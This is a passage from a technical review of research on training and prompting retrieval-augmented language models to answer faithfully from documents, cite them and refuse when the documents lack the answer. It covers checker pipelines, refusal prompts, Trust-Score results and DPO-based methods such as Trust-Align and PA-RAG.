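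| GLM-4-9B | 38.6 → 43.1 | 69.7 → 71.3 | 14.4 → 12.7 | 31.2 → 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 → 39.5 | 71.0 → 76.8 | 14.0 → 12.1 | 42.7 → 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.0 → 43.5 | 69.5 → 76.0 | 15.7 → 13.7 | 41.9 → 56.9 |

Citations improved in nine of the ten cases, by an average of about 13 points on ELI5. Correctness rose on ASQA and fell on ELI5. Some of that fall may be harmless, because the checker removes claims that the model remembered but the documents don't support, and those claims would have counted toward ALCE's correctness score.

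Citations also improved for all five models on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Results for correctness on these questions were mixed, perhaps because the second stage reads each passage separately.

The improvement in citations comes almost entirely from the checker. When Qian and colleagues removed it from the Llama3-8B system, citation F1 on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 68.9, slightly below the standard recipe. Correctness stayed at 41.6, so the gain in correctness seems to come from the extra drafting and rereading.

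As with the best-of-four method, TRUE is used for both checking and scoring, but some evidence suggests that this overlap doesn't explain the whole result. On 200 ASQA questions, citation F1 was 80.1 with TRUE as the checker and 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that wasn't used for scoring. When Llama3-8B checked its own answers, the score was 73.0. The checker therefore needs to be capable, but it can be a different model from the one used for scoring.

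Every statement that enters the last stage has passed TRUE's test, yet citation recall in the finished Llama3-8B answers on ASQA is only 81.1%. The model seems to add unsupported wording or misplace citations when it combines the statements. Checking the final text as well would be an obvious addition.

The whole procedure also takes a lot of compute. With five passages, it can call the model twelve times (one draft, five decisions about usefulness, up to five short answers and a rewrite), and it has to run TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters. Qian and colleagues measured only correctness and citations, so their results don't show whether the system refuses when it should.

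### What happens when the prompt asks for refusals?

Song and colleagues ran the standard recipe with the default prompt and with the refusal prompt, which adds an instruction to reply with a fixed apology if no document contains the answer. In this table, each arrow points from the default prompt's result to the refusal prompt's.

| Model | ASQA answered (%) | ASQA Trust-Score | QAMPARI answered (%) | QAMPARI Trust-Score | ELI5 answered (%) | ELI5 Trust-Score |
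|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b | 94.3 → 0 | 47.85 → 8.76 | 93.6 → 0 | 14.42 → 13.78 | 95.3 → 0.5 | 19.65 → 15.57 |
| LLaMA-2-13b | 97.6 → 17.4 | 34.19 → 25.58 | 97.8 → 26.5 | 8.73 → 20.00 | 96.5 → 46.4 | 14.93 → 26.50 |
| LLaMA-3-8b | 89.7 → 1.5 | 58.50 → 39.36 | 70.8 → 3.9 | 20.38 → 24.92 | 84.6 → 0 | 29.28 → 14.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.4 → 71.2 | 61.85 → 67.64 | 94.5 → 65.3 | 23.69 → 38.95 | 93.5 → 49.0 | 31.61 → 49.31 |
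| GPT-4 | 92.7 → 86.8 | 65.41 → 69.72 | 87.7 → 73.4 | 32.08 → 40.35 | 82.8 → 61.5 | 38.15 → 49.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.5 → 84.6 | 59.86 → 64.36 | 69.9 → 69.8 | 19.13 → 39.78 | 56.6 → 59.0 | 26.27 → 25.92 |
| *Share answerable* | *64.3* | | *29.5* | | *20.7* | |

The same refusal prompt that made LLaMA-2-7b useless improved GPT-4 somewhat. By default, GPT-4 refused 69 of the 948 ASQA questions, and 57 of those refusals were correct. With the refusal prompt, it refused 125, of which 98 were correct. The prompt therefore added 56 refusals, 41 of them correct, which is much better than guessing. But the documents lacked answers to 338 of the questions, so GPT-4 still answered 240 that it was told to refuse.

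Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed how often it answered, so refusing explains little of its large gain on QAMPARI. Under the default prompt, it answered 70% of the questions but scored exactly 0 for both correctness and citations. This looks more like a failure to format its lists as expected than a failure to find any answers.

LLaMA-3-8b's results suggest that it can recognize some unanswerable questions. Under the default prompt, which has no instruction to refuse, it declined 98 ASQA questions, and 69 of those refusals were correct. With the instruction, it declined 934. Of the 836 extra refusals, 268 (32%) were correct. About as many would have been correct if the model had picked the extra questions at random, so the instruction seems to have overridden whatever judgment the model had.

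Song and colleagues conclude that weaker models' willingness to answer is too sensitive to the prompt. They also say the refusal prompt tends to be more useful in more capable models, citing LLaMA-2-13b and LLaMA-3-8b as examples. Their figures only partly support this, since both models got worse on ASQA and LLaMA-3-8b also got worse on ELI5. The claim fits GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 much better.

Weak models can also refuse too little. With the refusal prompt, the Qwen-2.5 models answered 30% of ASQA questions at 0.5 billion parameters, 99% at 1.5 billion, 27% at 3 billion and 92% at 7 billion. None of the small open models scored above 54.34 F1_GR on ASQA, where refusing at random could score about 50. They mostly failed to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the prompt only affected whether they answered too often or refused too often.

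A conditional order may produce unconditional refusals because checking the condition is much harder than refusing, a plausible explanation that Song and colleagues don't test. The model must read five passages, most of which may be irrelevant, and establish that none of them has the answer, whereas it can refuse by just copying a sentence from the prompt.

One comparison weakly supports this. When LLaMA-3-8b received the refusal prompt without any documents, it answered 77.5% of the ASQA questions, compared with 1.5% when it had them. So the model refused nearly everything because of something about combining the refusal sentence with the full prompt, not because of the sentence alone.

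The worked examples could also matter. As Song and colleagues describe them, both end in a cited answer, so the prompt contains no example of a question that the model should refuse. Replacing one of them with a correct refusal would be easy to try.

Measuring refusals adds some uncertainty. With the refusal prompt, Song and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it closely matched the fixed apology. Under the default prompt, models refuse in their own words, so GPT-4o judged the responses. One response discussed the film *Thelma and Louise* at length before saying that the search results had no clear answer. The matching program didn't count this as a refusal, but GPT-4o and a human reader did. Such errors could shift the answered ratios a little, but they couldn't account for a fall from 94% to 0%.

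Anyone who deploys a small model should therefore test both prompts on a sample of questions before choosing one. The choice also affects research, because an experiment that gives every untrained model the refusal prompt tests LLaMA-2-7b with the prompt it performs worse with.

### Models that reason before they answer

If the difficult part is checking the documents before answering, a model that can write out its reasoning first should do better. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* before training the models. They compared reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B on ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, using a prompt with no worked examples.

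The reasoning version had the higher Trust-Score in eight of the nine comparisons. The largest gain was in F1_GR, which rose by about 13 points on average. With reasoning switched off, the Qwen3 models answered nearly everything. Qwen3-4B's F1_GR on ASQA was 42.53, barely above the 39.15 that a model gets by never refusing. Switching reasoning on lowered the answered ratio by 10 to 20 points, raised F1_GC by 5 to 25 points, and raised the overall Trust-Score by 5 to 10 points.

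The Qwen3 results are more convincing because the same model can run with or without reasoning, using the same weights. For LLaMA, Sim and colleagues had to use a separate model further trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and that training may have changed more than whether the model reasons before answering.

The ordinary LLaMA-3.1-8B answered only 1 to 4% of the questions, much as LLaMA-3-8b had done with the refusal prompt. LLaMA-3.1-8B's prompt had no worked examples, so such examples are unlikely to be the main cause of these low answer rates.

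Reasoning also takes extra computation, because the model must generate its working before every answer. But it needs no checker, the user doesn't have to train the model, and it improves the part of Trust-Score where ordinary prompting is weakest. Sim and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the scores further, so these models could do better than they did with prompting alone.

### Getting more out of worked examples

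Research on worked examples has continued, although some of it now combines them with training. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ask whether examples can change how a model uses its documents, instead of just showing it a format. They start with a much simplified model that predicts an answer *y* from features of the question, *x*₁, and features of the retrieved documents, *x*₂:

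*y* = *W*₁*x*₁ + *W*₂*x*₂

Suppose the prompt has *N* worked examples, and let *e*ᵢ be the model's error on example *i* (its prediction minus the right answer). Ordinary training would adjust the weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ to reduce these errors. One small step of such training, with step size η, would change the prediction for a new question by

Δ*y* = −(η/*N*) Σᵢ *e*ᵢ (*x*₁ᵢ · *x*₁ + *x*₂ᵢ · *x*₂)

Each example corrects the new prediction in proportion to the model's error on that example and to how closely its question and documents resemble the new ones. Li and colleagues prove that one layer of linear self-attention can make exactly this correction without changing any weights. (Self-attention is the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different parts of its prompt, and the linear kind is a simplified version.)

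If real models behaved this way, the best worked examples would resemble the new question and be ones the model would otherwise get wrong. Li and colleagues do not claim that real models behave this way. The match held in variations on the simple model but weakened when they added nonlinear layers and used real data with many extreme values.

They therefore use the mathematics to guide a more practical method. They keep the language model's own weights fixed and train a small add-on for it, along with a second network that reads a few worked examples and predicts how to adjust the add-on. A user can then supply new examples without any further training. Across seven sets of questions and two language models, this did better than the same add-on without the adjustment. The method combines prompting and training, and someone who can only send text to a closed model couldn't use it. The test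 sets, such as TriviaQA and HotpotQA, ask for short answers, so the gains are little evidence that the method would improve citations or refusals.

### What about current models?

The prompted Trust-Scores above come from models released between 2023 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. GPT-4 answered 71% of the ASQA questions it should have refused, but that rate may not hold for current models. Some newer models decline much more readily, as Qwen3.8 did in *MuninAI*, while others can still make false claims when their documents lack information, as Qwen3 32B did about copper horse armor.

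## How does preference training teach a model to stay with its documents?

Preference training teaches faithfulness through pairs of answers. The better answer in each pair should keep to the documents and cite them correctly, or refuse if they contain no answer. The worse one should contain a mistake the model might make. The loss function, which determines how each pair changes the model's weights, and the source of the pairs both affect what the model learns.

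### The DPO objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older procedure uses people's choices between answers to train a separate reward model, which can score any answer. The language model then writes new answers, and training pushes it toward the ones that score well. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the new answers. It works directly on stored pairs, by minimising this loss:

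Loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) ÷ π_ref(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) ÷ π_ref(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

- *x* is the whole input: instruction, documents and question.
- *y*⁺ is the better answer and *y*⁻ the worse one.
- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training writes exactly *y* when it receives *x*.
- π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.
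- β is a positive number that the trainer chooses. Song and colleagues used 0.5.
- σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each square bracket compares an answer's probability now with its probability before training. The logarithm of their ratio is 0 if the probability hasn't changed, positive if it has risen, and negative if it has fallen. The loss falls as the better answer's log-ratio rises relative to the worse answer's.

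Because the loss uses ratios to the reference model's probabilities, both responses in a pair start equal, with log-ratios of 0. If it compared raw probabilities, a one-sentence refusal would usually start far ahead of any particular 65-word answer because it is shorter.

The formula comes from the goal of the older procedure, which is to earn a high reward *r* while paying a penalty, β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. For any given reward, the model that does this best is

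π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating *Z*(*x*) would mean going through every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y*|*x*) ÷ π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices, gives the probability that a judge prefers *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ as σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)). Both answers have the same input, so *Z*(*x*) cancels, leaving the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. In effect, DPO trains the language model to use its own probabilities to predict which answer in each pair is better.

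*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the ratios in the loss implicitly discourage the model from moving away from the reference model, without a separate penalty, and that β sets the strength of this constraint. For the model's implied preference for the better answer to reach 90%, the gap between the two log-ratios has to reach 4.4 when β is 0.5 and 22 when β is 0.1. The model therefore ends up much further from where it began with the lower β.

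### One update, worked through

For the earlier lighthouse question, with the town history and the misprinted leaflet, the better answer gives 1887 and 31 metres, each with the right citation, while the worse answer gives 34 metres and cites the leaflet.

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +0.4 for the better answer and −1.2 for the worse one. The better answer is now about 1.5 times as probable as it was, and the worse one about 0.3 times. With β at 0.5:

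- 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8
- σ(0.8) = 0.69 (the match with the starting loss is a coincidence)
- Loss = −log 0.69 = 0.37

The next update again raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, but less strongly. DPO weights each pair by the model's implied probability that the worse answer is preferred, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31 for this pair. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round gets a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's writing can degenerate.

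The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Values of −0.4 and −2.0 have the same gap and give the same loss of 0.37, although the better answer is now only two-thirds as probable as before training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It isn't always harmful, but other answers gain the probability that the better answer loses. A deliberately tiny experiment used one prompt and one-token answers. When the two answers in the pair had similar meanings, the probability often went to words that meant the opposite of the better answer. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found displacement on test examples, and links it to pairs whose answers resemble each other. This is a concern for faithfulness training, where a good answer and a bad one may differ by only one number or citation.

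### From 10,000 questions to 70,000 inputs

Song and colleagues took the questions for Trust-Align from the training sets of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. They grouped the questions by topic and had Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, rate each group from 1 (common sense is enough) to 7 (an answer without looking anything up would probably be wrong). They chose first from groups rated 4 or higher, and took 3,000 questions each from ASQA and QAMPARI and 4,000 from ELI5.

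The filter makes sense because a model can answer an easy question without using the documents. However, the filter rates topics rather than what a particular model has memorized, so it probably let through many facts the models had already learned.

The next steps turned each question into several inputs:

1. A retriever found the 100 best-matching passages for each question, and Song and colleagues dropped questions for which it found nothing relevant.
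2. TRUE checked which gold claims each passage supported.
3. A program picked five passages that together covered as many gold claims as all 100.
4. For answerable inputs, the program combined passages in different ways and kept a selection that varied in which claims they supported. For unanswerable inputs, it chose passages that resembled the useful ones but supported no gold claim.
5. It shuffled the passages, so that a model couldn't do well by habitually citing, say, Document 1.

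This produced 69,503 inputs, or about seven for each question. The recombination is probably the cleverest part of the design, because a model has to use the documents to do well. If the lighthouse question were in the set, it might appear once with both documents, once with only the town history among irrelevant pages, and once with only irrelevant pages. The right responses would be the date and height, the date alone, and a refusal, respectively. A model that had memorised one answer to the question would get at least two of the three wrong.

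### The better answers

For an answerable input, a program first discarded any gold claims that the documents didn't support. GPT-4 then joined the remaining claims into a natural answer, marking each with its number. For ELI5, GPT-4 received only the question and the claims. For ASQA, it also received the supporting documents, with instructions not to add facts that couldn't be inferred from the claims. QAMPARI's answers are lists, so they needed no rewriting.

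The program then replaced the claim numbers with citations, so GPT-4 supplied the wording but did not choose the facts or the citations. For each sentence, the program looked for the smallest set of documents that supported every claim. For example, if Document 2 supports one of a sentence's two claims, Document 3 supports the other, and Document 5 supports both, the sentence should cite only Document 5.

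For an unanswerable input, the better answer was always the fixed apology. This trains the wrong response if the input is mislabeled, and one example suggests that can happen. The page for declare-lab's *trustalign_qwen2.5_7b*, one of the models that Song and colleagues released, has a sample prompt with the question about Virginia's state parks. Two passages in the prompt give the number of parks as 34. The reference answer is 38, which no passage supports, so the Trust-Align procedure would label the question unanswerable and make the apology the better answer, even though 34 would be faithful to the passages.

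Training on many such cases would be counterproductive. Nothing in the passages shows that 34 is wrong, so a model could only learn when to refuse by comparing the passages with its memory. The number of such cases in the training set is unclear, though facts that change over time seem especially likely to cause them.

### The worse answers

For the worse answers, Song and colleagues used about 41,000 flawed responses they had collected from their fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7b, rather than writing bad answers themselves or asking a model to make mistakes on purpose. That model had learned to imitate good answers to the seed questions, each with its five best passages, and the recombined inputs were harder than the ones it had trained on.

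Each pair therefore consists of a good answer and a faulty one from a model already trained on good answers. Because that model had learned the same format and style, the two answers should differ mainly in what they claim and cite. If the faulty answers had come from a model without this training, much of what DPO taught might have been about style.

The drawback is that every model, including the Qwen and Phi models, was trained on pairs containing LLaMA-2-7b's errors. Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure draws both answers in a pair from the reference model, so that training uses answers the model would write itself. A pair is probably less useful to a model that would never have made the error it contains.

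Rafailov and colleagues also advise starting from a model that has already learned to imitate suitable answers. The declare-lab page describes a similar combination, with imitation training on one dataset and DPO on preference pairs. The training ran on two graphics processors with 40GB of memory each, a modest setup for training a language model.

### Which errors to keep

To select the most useful errors, Song and colleagues gave each flawed response a severity score:

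Severity = 0.50 × (wrongly refused) + 0.50 × (wrongly answered) + 0.34 × (1 − citation precision) + 0.26 × (1 − citation recall) + 0.40 × (1 − answer correctness)

Each of the first two brackets is 1 if the response made that error and 0 if it didn't. The other terms increase as the citations and the answer get worse.

As an example, take the imaginary answer about the Pledge of Allegiance, which had a citation precision of 1/3, a citation recall of 1/2 and an answer correctness of 1/2. It answered an answerable question, so the first two terms are 0, and its severity is

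0.34 × 2/3 + 0.26 × 1/2 + 0.40 × 1/2 = 0.23 + 0.13 + 0.20 = 0.56

The same formula gives these results for other responses to answerable questions:

| Response | Severity |
|---|---|
| Every supported claim, but every citation wrong | 0.60 |
| The answer about the Pledge | 0.56 |
| A refusal | 0.50 |
| Perfect citations, but none of the gold claims | 0.40 |

Someone asking when "under God" was added to the Pledge might well prefer the half-right answer to a refusal, but the score ranks that answer lower. The weights reflect how common the errors were, rather than how much harm they do. Among three of the error types, redundant citations made up 34% of the errors, improper citations 26% and inaccurate answers 40%, and these shares are used as their weights. The two refusal errors are weighted 0.50 each, although wrongly answering was about one and a half times as common as wrongly refusing.

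The score also seems unable to rank answers to unanswerable questions. In Song and colleagues' counts, none of these answers is also counted as having a citation or accuracy error, which suggests that they all scored exactly 0.50. An answer with one unsupported detail would then score the same as one that was entirely invented.

Song and colleagues ranked the answerable and unanswerable inputs separately and kept the top half of each, which left about 19,000 pairs. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025), which reused the data to train a different system, reports that refusals make up about 25% of it.

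Song and colleagues later tried keeping only the quarter of examples with the most severe errors. For LLaMA-3-8b, this raised Trust-Score from 54.95 to 57.73 on QAMPARI and from 44.87 to 47.55 on ELI5, while the ASQA score barely changed (69.23 to 68.96). They suggest that the milder errors are repetitive and that the larger set may cause overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples.

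The benefit is less clear across all nine models and three datasets. The smaller set did better in 16 of 27 cases, and the average gain was only about 0.3 points. LLaMA-3.2-3b lost about 5 points on both ASQA and ELI5, and answered only 4.1% of the ELI5 questions. Half as many pairs therefore seem to work about as well in most cases. The experiment varied only the number of errors kept, so it doesn't show whether choosing by severity is better than choosing at random.

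### What happens without some of the data?

The clearest result comes from removing every unanswerable question from the training set. These are the scores on ASQA:

| Model | Training data | Answered (%) | F1_AC | F1_GR | F1_GC | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b | Full | 65.30 | 52.48 | 66.12 | 83.94 | 67.51 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | Answerable only | 100 | 51.79 | 39.15 | 77.37 | 56.10 |
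| LLaMA-3-8b | Full | 56.43 | 53.94 | 65.49 | 88.26 | 69.23 |
| LLaMA-3-8b | Answerable only | 100 | 56.54 | 39.15 | 81.39 | 59.03 |

When the training data had no unanswerable questions, both models learned to answer everything. LLaMA-3-8b had previously refused nearly everything when given the refusal prompt. Most of the 10-point fall in its Trust-Score comes directly from F1_GR, which drops to the score a model gets if it never refuses.

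*Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that small models refused too often when the prompt included an instruction to refuse. Without that instruction, they answered 79% of questions whose context was wrong. The paper therefore proposes DPO on examples with sufficient and insufficient context, so that the model learns when to answer and when to refuse.

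Song and colleagues also removed one group of errors at a time from LLaMA-2-7b's training data. The effects on Trust-Score were much smaller:

| Training data | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.51 | 51.75 | 44.75 |
| Without the recombined inputs | 66.01 | 49.97 | 42.52 |
| Without inaccurate answers | 66.06 | 50.36 | 41.77 |
| Without citation errors | 65.98 | 50.81 | 43.26 |
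| Without refusal errors | 66.24 | 51.29 | 42.72 |

They conclude that each type of error matters, and removing any one of them lowered the score. But some differences are small enough to be noise. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same fully trained LLaMA-2-7b scores 51.04 on QAMPARI instead of 51.75. This 0.71 gap is larger than the 0.46 loss from removing refusal errors.

The results also give little sign that training on one type of error mainly prevents that type. On ASQA, removing citation errors from the training data lowered the citation score, F1_GC, from 83.94 to 81.51, but removing inaccurate answers lowered it slightly further, to 81.20. F1_GR fell by 2.2 to 2.8 points whichever type was removed. In every case the model also answered more questions, between 77% and 79% compared with 65% for the full set. These models resemble LLaMA-2-7b after imitation alone, which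 answered 80% and had a Trust-Score of 65.42.

That similarity may explain why the model trained without refusal errors still refused 21% of the ASQA questions, while the model trained only on answerable questions refused none. Any flawed response to an unanswerable question is by definition a refusal error, so removing refusal errors should have removed every pair with an unanswerable question. Most likely, the first model had already learned to refuse by imitating apologies before it was trained on any pairs. If so, a model can learn from good examples alone that refusing is sometimes right, and contrasting them with worse answers mainly makes it refuse more often and somewhat more accurately.

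### SimPO in place of DPO

To see whether their data worked with another formula, Song and colleagues tried *SimPO* (2024), a method that needs no reference model. *MDPO* (2025) writes its loss as

Loss = −log σ( (β ÷ |*y*⁺|) log π(*y*⁺|*x*) − (β ÷ |*y*⁻|) log π(*y*⁻|*x*) − γ )

where |*y*| is the length of an answer in tokens (words or pieces of words). Dividing by length gives an average per token, so a short refusal has no automatic advantage over a long answer. The number γ is a margin by which the better answer should win.

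Training without a reference model can save 70 to 140GB of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *SimPO* acknowledges that DPO could save as much if trainers ran the reference model separately, though they usually don't. But without a reference model, nothing keeps the model being trained close to its starting point, so it can drift further.

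On ASQA, LLaMA-2-7b scored almost the same with SimPO (67.28) as with DPO (67.51). LLaMA-3-8b scored lower with SimPO (66.94) than with DPO (69.23), mainly because answer correctness was lower with SimPO. Imitation alone had given LLaMA-3-8b 66.45, so SimPO added little. The pairs can therefore work without a reference model, but two models on one dataset are weak evidence that the choice of formula doesn't matter.

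### What does the worse answer add?

Imitation makes a good answer more probable without identifying which alternatives are bad. Suppose the good answer is "It opened in 1887 (Document 1)", and the model tends to write "It opened in 1887 (Documents 1 and 2)". Imitating the good answer mostly reinforces "It opened in 1887", which the model could already write and which also begins the bad answer. In DPO, these shared opening words affect both answers' probabilities equally and cancel out, so training acts on the choice of citation.

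Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the model that DPO would produce under ideal conditions, if the better and worse answers for each input were independent random draws:

π_DPO(*y*|*x*) ∝ [π_better(*y*|*x*) ÷ π_worse(*y*|*x*)]^(1/β) × π_ref(*y*|*x*)

Here π_better and π_worse are the shares of the better and worse answers that are *y*, and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose 80% of the better answers cite only Document 1 and 20% cite both documents, while 30% of the worse answers cite only Document 1 and 70% cite both. Suppose also that the reference model is equally likely to do either. A model that imitated the better answers perfectly would cite only Document 1 in 80% of its own. Because DPO contrasts the better answers with the worse ones, it can make the model more consistent than the examples it learned from, citing only Document 1 in 90% of its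 answers with β at 1 and 99% with β at 0.5.

The same formula shows that worse answers add nothing if β is 1 and they are ordinary samples from the reference model. The right-hand side then reduces to π_better, which is what imitation would give. Trust-Align meets neither condition, since its β is 0.5 and its worse answers are selected mistakes.

Pan and colleagues, however, found that performance changed little when they kept the better answers fixed and varied the quality of the worse ones. Improving the better answers helped consistently. They studied preference training in general rather than cited answers, where a worse answer can isolate a specific fault. Still, their results raise the possibility that Trust-Align works mainly because its better answers are good. Song and colleagues' experiments with removing types of error can't settle this, because they removed the better answer in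 each pair along with the worse one. A fairer test is to train on the same better answers with and without the worse ones, and models trained on both usually do better.

Another experiment by Song and colleagues also fits Pan and colleagues' view. They used GPT-4 as a critic to correct flawed responses. Given the correct answers and supporting facts, it made the smallest changes that would correct each response, then checked each statement against the documents and corrected the citations. The two answers in each pair therefore differed only where something was wrong. LLaMA-2-7b scored 66.22 on ASQA, 49.98 on QAMPARI and 40.63 on ELI5 with these pairs, which was worse than with Trust-Align. This suggests that focusing on the exact mistake isn't all that matters. A patched response may be a worse example to learn from than one built from supported claims. Likelihood displacement is another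 possible cause, since the answers in each pair were so similar.

Preference training also can't correct errors that the pipeline doesn't detect. The page for the trained Qwen model includes an answer to a question about who has scored the most goals in world football. The answer names Josef Bican, with at least 805, and credits the figure to the International Federation of Football History & Statistics. The cited passage credits it to the Rec.Sport.Soccer Statistics Foundation and mentions the Federation only for giving Bican an award. The next sentence of the answer names the right source, so the answer contradicts itself. Nearly everything else in the faulty sentence is in the passage, which makes the mistake easy for an entailment model to miss. If TRUE misses a mistake like this when it checks the citations, the mistake adds nothing to the severity score, and the response may never be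 used as the worse answer in a preference pair.

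## What other kinds of preference have models been trained on?

DPO uses the same formula regardless of why one answer in a pair is preferred. Trust-Align prefers answers that an entailment model judges to be supported by the documents. Other researchers have built training data around people's opinions, the quality of the citations, agreement with a passage that contradicts the model's memory, or a correct final answer. These choices affect what a model does when its documents are wrong, irrelevant or missing the answer.

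### Human judgement of support

Researchers rewarded supported answers before DPO existed. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write answers with references. People compared pairs of answers to the same question, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. On ELI5 questions, judges preferred its answers 56% of the time over those written by the people who had demonstrated the task, and 69% of the time over the top-voted Reddit answers.

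DeepMind's GopherCite backed each answer with an exact quotation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*, asked raters whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and used the raters' preferences for reinforcement learning. On selected ELI5 questions, 67% of the responses passed both tests. This rose to 80% when the system declined the third of the questions whose answers the reward model scored lowest. The language model itself hadn't learned when to refuse.

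Human comparisons of this kind are expensive because each judge has to read the evidence as well as the answers. In *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment*, Naseem, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead trained a reward model on existing entailment data and synthetic examples, with no labels from people or large commercial models. They then used it to train Mistral-7B-Instruct with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers to be much better grounded.

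### Better citations

A citation to a 100-word passage still leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents FRONT, a training method that has the model pick out supporting quotes and then write an answer guided by them. For the lighthouse question, the model would copy "The lighthouse at Harrow Point opened in 1887" from the town history before writing the date. The quote helps the model choose the right citation and is quick for the reader to check.

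In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) rewarded models separately for correctness, citation recall and citation precision. If an answer has three good citations and one bad one, a single score for the whole answer doesn't identify the bad one. They used the separate rewards in PPO, and LLaMA-2-7B trained this way outperformed GPT-3.5 on the ALCE datasets.

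Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024) used DPO instead in *PA-RAG*, with three sets of preference pairs, each for a different fault. Some of them work at Baidu, which later included the method in its blueprint for AI search, *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

The model starts by imitating about 59,000 good answers. ChatGPT wrote these with the reference answers as hints, and a program used TRUE to check the citations. Where a citation failed, the program tried other combinations of documents, and it also removed citations that weren't needed. The model then goes through three rounds of DPO, with about 48,000 pairs in all:

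1. **Completeness.** The documents contain all the reference answers, and the better response includes them all. To get a worse response, the program hides some of the useful documents and has the model answer from the rest. With the leaflet hidden, for example, the model might give only the lighthouse's date.
2. **Noise.** The program adds four useless documents, two related to the question and two unrelated. The better response is still the complete one. The worse one is what the model wrote when it saw all these documents and left something out.
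3. **Citations.** The input includes the response up to the point where the model made a bad citation. The two continuations are the corrected citation and the bad one.

These are the results on ASQA after each step, with correctness as defined by ALCE:

| Training so far | LLaMA-2-7b correctness | LLaMA-2-7b citation F1 | LLaMA-3-8b correctness | LLaMA-3-8b citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.61 | 25.73 | 34.77 | 50.94 |
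| Imitation | 37.98 | 72.83 | 38.52 | 74.18 |
| + completeness pairs | 43.95 | 72.70 | 44.16 | 77.35 |
| + noise pairs | 46.37 | 73.37 | 47.35 | 77.77 |
| + citation pairs | 46.16 | 77.24 | 47.03 | 80.94 |

Most of the improvement in citations came from imitation, before the models were trained on any preference pairs. For LLaMA-2-7b, imitation accounts for 47 of the 52 points gained. The preference pairs contributed most of the improvement in correctness, about 8 points for each model. Models may be able to learn to cite documents largely by copying good examples, but using everything relevant in the documents seems harder to learn that way.

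The order of the rounds also mattered. When Wu and colleagues skipped the completeness round and went straight to the noise round, LLaMA-2-7b's correctness on ASQA fell from 37.98 to 25.91. Mixing the two sets of pairs gave 33.72, and training on noise before completeness gave 44.74. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn to use documents before it can learn to ignore some of them. This explanation is reasonable, but they tested the order on only one model.

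Wu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the better responses from the first two rounds without seeing the worse ones. Correctness was 38.93 after the completeness round and 32.17 after the noise round, compared with 43.95 and 46.37 for DPO. This is evidence against the possibility, raised by Pan and colleagues' experiments, that nearly all the benefit of preference training comes from the better answers. However, the drop to 32.17 is strange because the target responses are the same in both rounds apart from their citation numbers, so imitating them again shouldn't lower correctness so much. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, but poorly chosen training settings could also explain it.

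### Which statements need a citation?

ALCE penalizes every statement without a citation, though readers may care about some citations more than others. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, gave 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence should have a citation. Wikipedia's editors had flagged all the sentences for a problem such as vague wording or a doubtful claim. Removing broken sentences left 2,596 judgements.

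People most wanted citations for medical claims, which they chose over vaguely worded sentences 76% of the time. Language models matched the human choice only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They chose sentences that editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did, possibly because that label is so common in their training data. Llama 70B chose such sentences 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people. Most models chose sentences with numbers or people's names less often than people did.

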